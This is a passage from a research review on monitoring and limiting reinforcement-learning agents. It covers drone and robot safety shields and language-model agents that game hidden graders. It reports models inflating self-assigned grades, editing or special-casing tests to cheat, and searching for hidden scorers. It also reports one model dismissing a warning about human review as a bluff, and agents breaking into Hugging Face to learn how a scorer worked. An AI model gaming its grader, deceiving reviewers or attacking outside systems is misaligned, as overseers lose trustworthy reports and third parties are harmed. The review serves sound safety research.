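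Jin and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world and then tested it in two altered versions. In one, new obstacles blocked its usual route. In the other, a gate stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the length of the agent's route relative to the shortest possible one, averaged over several starting cells.

| Method | New obstacles | Delayed gate | Computing time per step, new obstacles |
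|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Collides | Collides | – |
| Shield that only stops the agent | Never arrives | 1.000 | – |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrives | 1.073 | – |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.15 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.76 s |
| No shield, retrained in the new world | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.72 s |

The shield that only stopped the agent kept it safe in both tests, but in the first it left the agent standing in front of the obstacle forever. In the second, waiting happened to be the best plan. Looking one step ahead was enough to find a way around the obstacle, but it took more computation. The result doesn't carry over easily to moving obstacles. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in the researchers' grids, and a shield that must allow for all of them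 leaves the agent little room to move.

### Stopping for good

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) considers a permanent stop. An unverified autopilot flies a six-rotor drone, and a separate monitor can cut the rotors and open a parachute. The monitor is a Q-learner with two actions, continue and deploy. Its reward is −1 if the drone leaves its assigned airspace, −α if the monitor deploys the parachute, and 0 otherwise.

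The parameter α sets the limit. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for deploying the parachute and 1 for leaving the airspace, so the expected penalty for continuing equals the chance that the drone will leave. If we ignore discounting and the option of deploying later, the monitor should open the parachute when that chance exceeds 10 percent. With α = 0.5, it should wait until the chance exceeds 50 percent.

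Training the monitor was difficult because a parachute can't be put back once it opens. If the monitor picks a random action on 1 percent of steps, and half of those actions are "deploy", it has a 92 percent chance of opening the parachute by accident during a 500-step flight, so it rarely learns what a completed flight is worth. In the first experiments, the monitor deployed on every flight. The researchers solved this by first training it on flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge of the airspace.

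The trained monitor consistently balanced safety and completed flights better than the fixed-distance rule in simulated wind that pushed an unmonitored drone out of its airspace on about a quarter of flights. The monitor used a weighted sum of nine features, such as speed, wind and distance from the edge. Lazarus and colleagues chose this over a neural network because people can check it.

### Calling a human

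*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a value estimate to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. The robot learns by imitating a person, not from a task reward, but it also trains a Q-function that estimates the discounted probability of finishing the task. The method defines risk as 1 minus this estimate. The robot hands control to the person if the risk is too high or the situation is too unfamiliar, and it measures unfamiliarity by how much several copies of its policy disagree.

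The person chooses how often the robot may ask for help, for example on 1 percent of steps, and the algorithm sets each limit so that 1 percent of the states the robot has visited lie beyond it. This makes the person's workload predictable. But the robot asks in the states that are riskiest compared with the others it has visited, whether or not they are dangerous, so a very reliable robot and a very poor one could ask equally often.

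The main test was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. The robot called a human because of novelty on 1.15 percent of steps and because of risk on 0.79 percent. The table compares this method with versions that used only one of the triggers, and with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. The call counts include only successful attempts.

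| Trigger | Calls per attempt after training | Success with help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and novelty | 1.35 | 20 of 20 | 73 of 100 |
| Risk only | 0.33 | 12 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
| Novelty only | 1.39 | 18 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
| The person decides | 1.15 | 20 of 20 | 57 of 100 |

The version that relied on the value estimate alone asked for help least often and failed most often when help was available. Each version had also trained its own policy, so the trigger may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the researchers' reason for adding the second trigger, that a learned value is unreliable in states unlike those the robot has seen. Value limits in general have the same problem, since a new kind of fault is likely to put an agent in unfamiliar states.

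Ten people then supervised three such robots at once while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened 7.9 times on average and found 33 matching pairs in the game, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With LazyDAgger, the best of the earlier algorithms in which the robot asks for help, they intervened 10.0 times and found 21 pairs, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. When people had to monitor all three robots themselves, they intervened 10.6 times and the robots again completed 5.1 tasks.

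On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger called a human an average of 0.4 times per attempt and succeeded in all 15 attempts. Without human help, it succeeded in 12 of 15. A robot trained only to copy recorded demonstrations never succeeded.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a later method that learns from people when to ask for help. A Q-function predicts whether a person would step in, and the robot asks for help when the prediction is high. It asks less often as it masters the task. Learning from people would be a drawback for detecting tampering, because people who can't see the tampering never step in, so the Q-function learns to predict that they won't.

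### How many alarms are real

These monitors dealt with frequent problems. Faults in a deployed system may be rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and a monitor detects 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal episodes. In a million episodes:

- 100 have a fault, and the monitor detects 99 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the monitor raises 9,999 false alarms.

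Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are real. If faults occurred in a quarter of episodes, as in the drone simulation, about 97 of every 100 alarms from the same monitor would be real. Tests with frequent faults can therefore make a monitor seem far more trustworthy than it would be in use.

For half the alarms to be real, the designers would have to cut false alarms to about 1 in 10,000 normal episodes. They could also require a second monitor to confirm each alarm. If the second monitor were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 98 of the real alarms and 100 of the false ones. Two networks trained on the same data would probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding the second would help less.

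The right response depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a stop costs an hour of work, a handover takes a person five minutes, and an alert takes one minute to check. Suppose also that stopping prevents all the harm from a fault, handing over prevents 90 percent, and an alert prevents half because the person reacts late. If 1 alarm in 102 is real, the cost for each real fault is:

| Response | Cost of 102 alarms | Harm that remains | Cheapest when a fault does harm worth |
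|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1.7 hours | 50% | Under 17 hours |
| Hand over | 8.5 hours | 10% | 17 to 935 hours |
| Stop | 102 hours | None | Over 935 hours |

These figures are invented, but with any monitor that raises many false alarms, stopping is worthwhile only when a fault would be very harmful. Alerts can also become less useful, because a person who has checked a hundred false alarms may not look carefully at the next one. Stopping can also be unsafe. A drone that cuts its rotors needs a parachute, and a car can't simply stop on a motorway.

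### Limits on task values and limits on safety estimates

None of these experiments stopped an agent because its estimate of its own task reward was too high. Only van Hasselt and colleagues checked task values against an upper limit, and they recorded the crossings without acting on them.

| Study | What the monitor checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| van Hasselt and colleagues | Task values above the possible maximum | Records the crossing |
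| Eysenbach and colleagues | Low chance of returning to the start | Gives control to the reset policy |
| Wagener and colleagues | More risk than the backup policy | Gives control to the backup policy |
| Jin and colleagues | Possible unsafe states within N steps | Finds a safe action |
| Lazarus and colleagues | Deploying worth more than continuing | Ends the flight |
| Hoque and colleagues | Low chance of success, or novelty | Gives control to a person |

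A separate safety estimate can warn of danger that doesn't affect the task reward. Designers can also often describe what they want to avoid, such as falling off a cliff, even when they don't know how much reward honest work can earn. But the estimate detects only the dangers they thought of. The warehouse robot pressing its counter can easily return to its starting point, is in a familiar place, and breaks no physical limit. If its sensors record each press as a delivery, its estimated chance of success is also high, and all the safety monitors in the table would let it continue.

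A limit on task value might catch this robot but would miss a drone drifting towards the edge of its airspace, so using both kinds of limit is better than using only one. The experiments also did not test an agent that tries to deceive its monitor. The robots could not alter the Q-functions that the monitors relied on, and they did not practise doing so in training.

### Splitting the value into parts

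Even a correct value estimate may be of little use to an overseer. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes imagines noticing that an advanced AI is thinking about its own thinking. The AI might be planning to sabotage its overseers' tools, or improving its reasoning in a way they would approve of, but in both cases its value function would show only that the thought has high value. This objection holds for any value inside the possible range, but an impossible value, such as 14 on a scale that ends at 10, does reveal a fault.

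His remedy is to keep the sources of reward separate. Designers usually build a reward by adding several components. They would give the learning rule each component, rather than only the sum, and it would learn a separate value for each. The agent would add up these values to choose an action, so it would behave as before, but an overseer could see which components made a value high.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 0.5 when the counter registers a box and 0.5 when a camera detects a new box on the shelf. Carrying a box in is worth 5.26 in total, or 2.63 from each source. Pressing the counter at every step is worth 5 from the counter and nothing from the camera. A limit of 3 on the value from the counter would catch this, but a limit of 6 on the total would not, because pressing the counter is worth less in total than carrying a box in.

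The split would also let designers correct a reward more quickly. When they change an ordinary reward, the values adjust gradually, because each update passes the change back by one step. In a ten-step task, the value of the first step may not begin to change until about the tenth run. With separate values, designers could give the unwanted component a weight of zero, and the agent would ignore it the next time it compared actions. They could also use the lowest component instead of the sum, so that the agent acts only if every component favours the action.

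Byrnes would keep a single policy, which suggests actions for the value function to compare. An agent might therefore continue an old habit for a while after the correction if it acted without using the value function. He expects dangerous new plans to involve the value function, which is plausible for an agent that plans but not guaranteed. He estimates that learning separate values would add only a few percent to the computation, whereas learning separate policies as well would multiply it.

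That estimate comes from reasoning about how networks are built, not from a test, and Byrnes describes the post as brainstorming. Commenters pointed him to successor features, an existing method that learns a value with several parts and can adapt quickly when the reward changes. They also mentioned OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and had extra prediction outputs that its developers added mainly for diagnosis.

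Separate values still show only where the robot expects reward to come from, not how it plans to get it. If the robot learned to press the counter and hold a picture of a full shelf in front of the camera, both values would rise together, and the overseer would see the same balance between them as for real deliveries.

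## Language model agents and scoring they cannot see

Most language models trained by reinforcement learning never see their reward, because it doesn't appear in the text they read. The model writes an answer, a grader (often a program that runs tests on code) scores it, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Hidden graders are common in coding environments. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, the agent sees a specification but not the tests that grade the requested behaviour.

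A language model agent that cannot see its score may still have information about how the score is calculated. Its training data may include descriptions of how companies train and grade models, and the files it works on may include test scripts.

### Models that set their own reward

Hiding the reward also doesn't help if the model can control it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

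- **Control:** an external score set the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade was the reward.

In Selfgrade, a grade above the recent average makes both the answer and the grade more likely, even when the answer is poor. Africa and Ting prove that if a top grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r on each step, inflating the grade is worth at least 1 − r more than any honest action.

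On summarisation, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. The gap in Honest may partly reflect the accuracy measure, which counts overlap with a reference summary, so even a good summary can score low. On the other two tasks, where the right answer is clear, the gap in Honest was near zero or negative, but in Selfgrade it was still about 0.20 for film reviews. A model could inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where its accuracy reached 0.75.

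Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompt, so the model could not learn from the prompt that its grade mattered. It learned to inflate its grade only through the training updates, much as the warehouse robot learned to bump the counter. Removing the model's control over the reward reduced the inflation. Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them. The models they tested were small, and giving oneself a high grade is about the simplest form of tampering.

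### Hiding the test files

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested concealment more directly. They took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a function might have to return 4 for some input to meet the specification, but 5 to pass the test. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated.

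The main comparison used tasks based on real software projects. With the test files open to reading and editing, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the tasks with contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 percent. Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the files:

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | Normal |
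| Read only | Less frequent, especially for Opus 4.1 | Restored |
| Hidden | Near zero | Reduced |

Making the test files read-only worked well for Opus 4.1 because the model mostly cheated by editing them. Read-only files don't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. GPT-5 and o3 also used this method, along with more elaborate ones, such as creating an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

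Hiding the test removes the opportunity to cheat, because an agent that can't see the test can't know that it should return 5. The near-zero rate for hidden tests therefore doesn't show whether the agent would still cheat if it could. Most of the few solutions that passed seemed to be code written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

How much honest performance falls depends on what the designers hide. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares agents working through a series of requests for changes to the same software, with or without the tests for earlier requests in their files. These tests check that a change hasn't broken anything that worked before. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher with the tests present. The tests for the new request stayed hidden in both cases, so the difference reflects only part of the performance lost by hiding everything.

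Designers can also show an agent some tests and hold others back. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests check features one at a time and the held-out tests combine them. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones, and smaller models showed larger gaps. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The held-out tests exposed this cheating but evidently didn't prevent it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a gap isn't always a sign of cheating, since a program written in good faith can pass three visible tests and still contain a bug.

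*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that built prediction models from tables of data. A process reward tracked how well the agents worked, while the final score came from a hidden test that ran only once. The researchers told some agents to maximise the process reward. When its criteria were hidden, the reward rose by only 0.003 and quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050. When the criteria were disclosed, the reward rose by only 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039. The best ordinary method scored 0.754 on the same quality scale. These agents were not learning from the reward, however, and training might have made them better at raising it.

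### Acting on a guess about the grader

A model that can't see its grader may still act on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to change their beliefs. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who demand honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete a coding task by breaking that promise.

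The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during training for capability and before any safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend more on its beliefs about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a report. It also appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to honesty.

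Hiding the criteria from such a model makes its behavior depend on what it guesses they are. If it guesses that the grader rewards honesty, it will mostly behave honestly, but it will lose that reason for honesty if its guess changes. Designers could try to plant a convenient belief, as this experiment did, but the model would have to keep that belief despite everything it later learned about its training.

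Models also try to guess how they are scored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 reasoned more about scoring and oversight, including possible hidden tests, as its capability training went on. It also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there. On some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, versions of o3 did this in up to a third of attempts.

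Obscuring the information may not help much. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a LessWrong post, describes a task in which a hint about the reward conflicts with the instruction. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version did. It still did so when the researchers wrote the hint in an obscure, very hard-to-read programming language, which the model decoded by reasoning alone. It also sometimes followed the hint after being warned that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases it concluded that the warning was a bluff. The released version of o3, which had been through safety training, followed the hint less often.

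Some of this awareness never appears in a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is the closest thing to a test of the adversarial blinding that Amodei and colleagues proposed, but the lower reward could mean less cheating, less useful work, or both.

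### Whether a hidden scorer invites a search

Yampolskiy expected capable systems to attack whatever protects their reward, and the causal analysis of tampering showed why an agent might uncover a hidden display. A language model agent's incentive to look for hidden scoring depends on how well it can perform without seeing it.

Suppose an agent can't do a task honestly but knows two ways to cheat. One passes if the scorer checks only the final answer, and the other passes if the scorer also checks how the agent reached it. If both kinds of scorer are equally likely, an agent that guesses passes half the time, while an agent that first finds out which scorer it faces always passes. Knowing the scorer therefore raises the agent's average score by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a task that the agent can do honestly 95 percent of the time, it raises the average score by at most 0.05.

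Disclosing the scorer would remove the agent's reason to search for it, but the agent could then immediately choose a way to cheat that works. Concealment is therefore better if designers can block the search or catch the agent searching, but worse if the search does more damage than the cheating would.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents did not know exactly how the scorer worked, and wrongly believed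 it would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way.

Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the calculation above gives the strongest incentive to look in such cases. But the incident can't show that concealment caused the attack, because there was no comparison group of agents that knew the scoring rules. The impossible tasks and the agents' contact with one another may have mattered as much. If the agents had been told that the scorer ignored their methods, they might have cheated undetected by submitting illegitimately obtained answers, instead of mounting a serious attack on Hugging Face.

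The investigation was also limited, because Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on about a week of activity, and judged motives largely from what the agents wrote. Even so, one case is enough to show that agents won't always accept not knowing how their work is scored. Højmark and colleagues cite a milder example, a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests.

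Designers can also reduce the incentive by giving the agent a better option when honest work fails. If reporting an impossible task earned 0.9 in the example, finding out about the scorer would be worth only 0.1. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a similar option without changing any reward. Agents could stop and flag a task for a human, which cut cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

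Clearer instructions also reduced cheating and, like the previous measure, hid nothing from the agents. On a set of shorter programming problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to tailor its code to pass, reduced its cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent. With the same instructions, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time.

### Reading values from a language model

Value limits are harder to apply to language models than concealment is. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model usually has no explicit table of values, so designers setting a limit must first build a value estimate or find one inside the model.

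Developers can train a separate value network to forecast the reward for a partly written answer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) notes that training, calibrating and running another large model takes substantial resources. It proposes a less demanding method that predicts the reward from the internal activations the language model already computes while writing.

Because such a prediction is possible, keeping a value estimate out of the text a model reads may be weak concealment, since the model's activations may already contain much of the same information.

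Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for where a model encodes the probability that it will finish with a correct answer. They trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations, to estimate this probability. The probe learned much as a Q-learner does, by comparing each estimate with the next one. It worked about as well with fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer as with all of them.

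The researchers then switched off the most informative 1 percent of neurons in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. Scores on tests of factual recall, which the researchers ran for one layer, changed by only a few points. This suggests that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses them as a value estimate. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because some of these neurons may also have unusually large activations, and switching off such neurons could harm the model's performance for other reasons.

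An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), found something closer to Q-learning in Llama 3 70B. The model played a simple game in which it made two choices and then received a reward. One feature inside the model had a correlation of 0.58 with the difference between a Q-learner's target and its old estimate. Switching off this feature made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner. But the feature concerned rewards that the researchers reported in the prompt, not the hidden reward that designers use in training.

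None of these studies stopped a model when a reading crossed a limit, and the readings may not be accurate enough for that. At the end of an answer, Xu and colleagues' probe in most cases rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one at least 80 percent of the time. At 80 percent, a limit that falsely flags 5 percent of correct answers would catch only about a third of wrong ones, if the readings for both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

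It is also unclear where to set the limit, because when the reward is either 0 or 1, honest success and successful cheating can both have a value near 1. A high reading would be stronger evidence of cheating on a task designers know is impossible, like those in *ImpossibleBench*, because honest work can't earn the reward. But the probe would have to predict the reward. One trained to predict correct answers, like Xu and colleagues', might give a low reading just as the model was about to cheat.

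Designers would also have to decide whether the model learns from being stopped. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against probes may teach it to avoid detection. A limit that records each stop as a reward of 0 would create pressure to avoid detection, but one that halts the run and leaves the weights unchanged would not.
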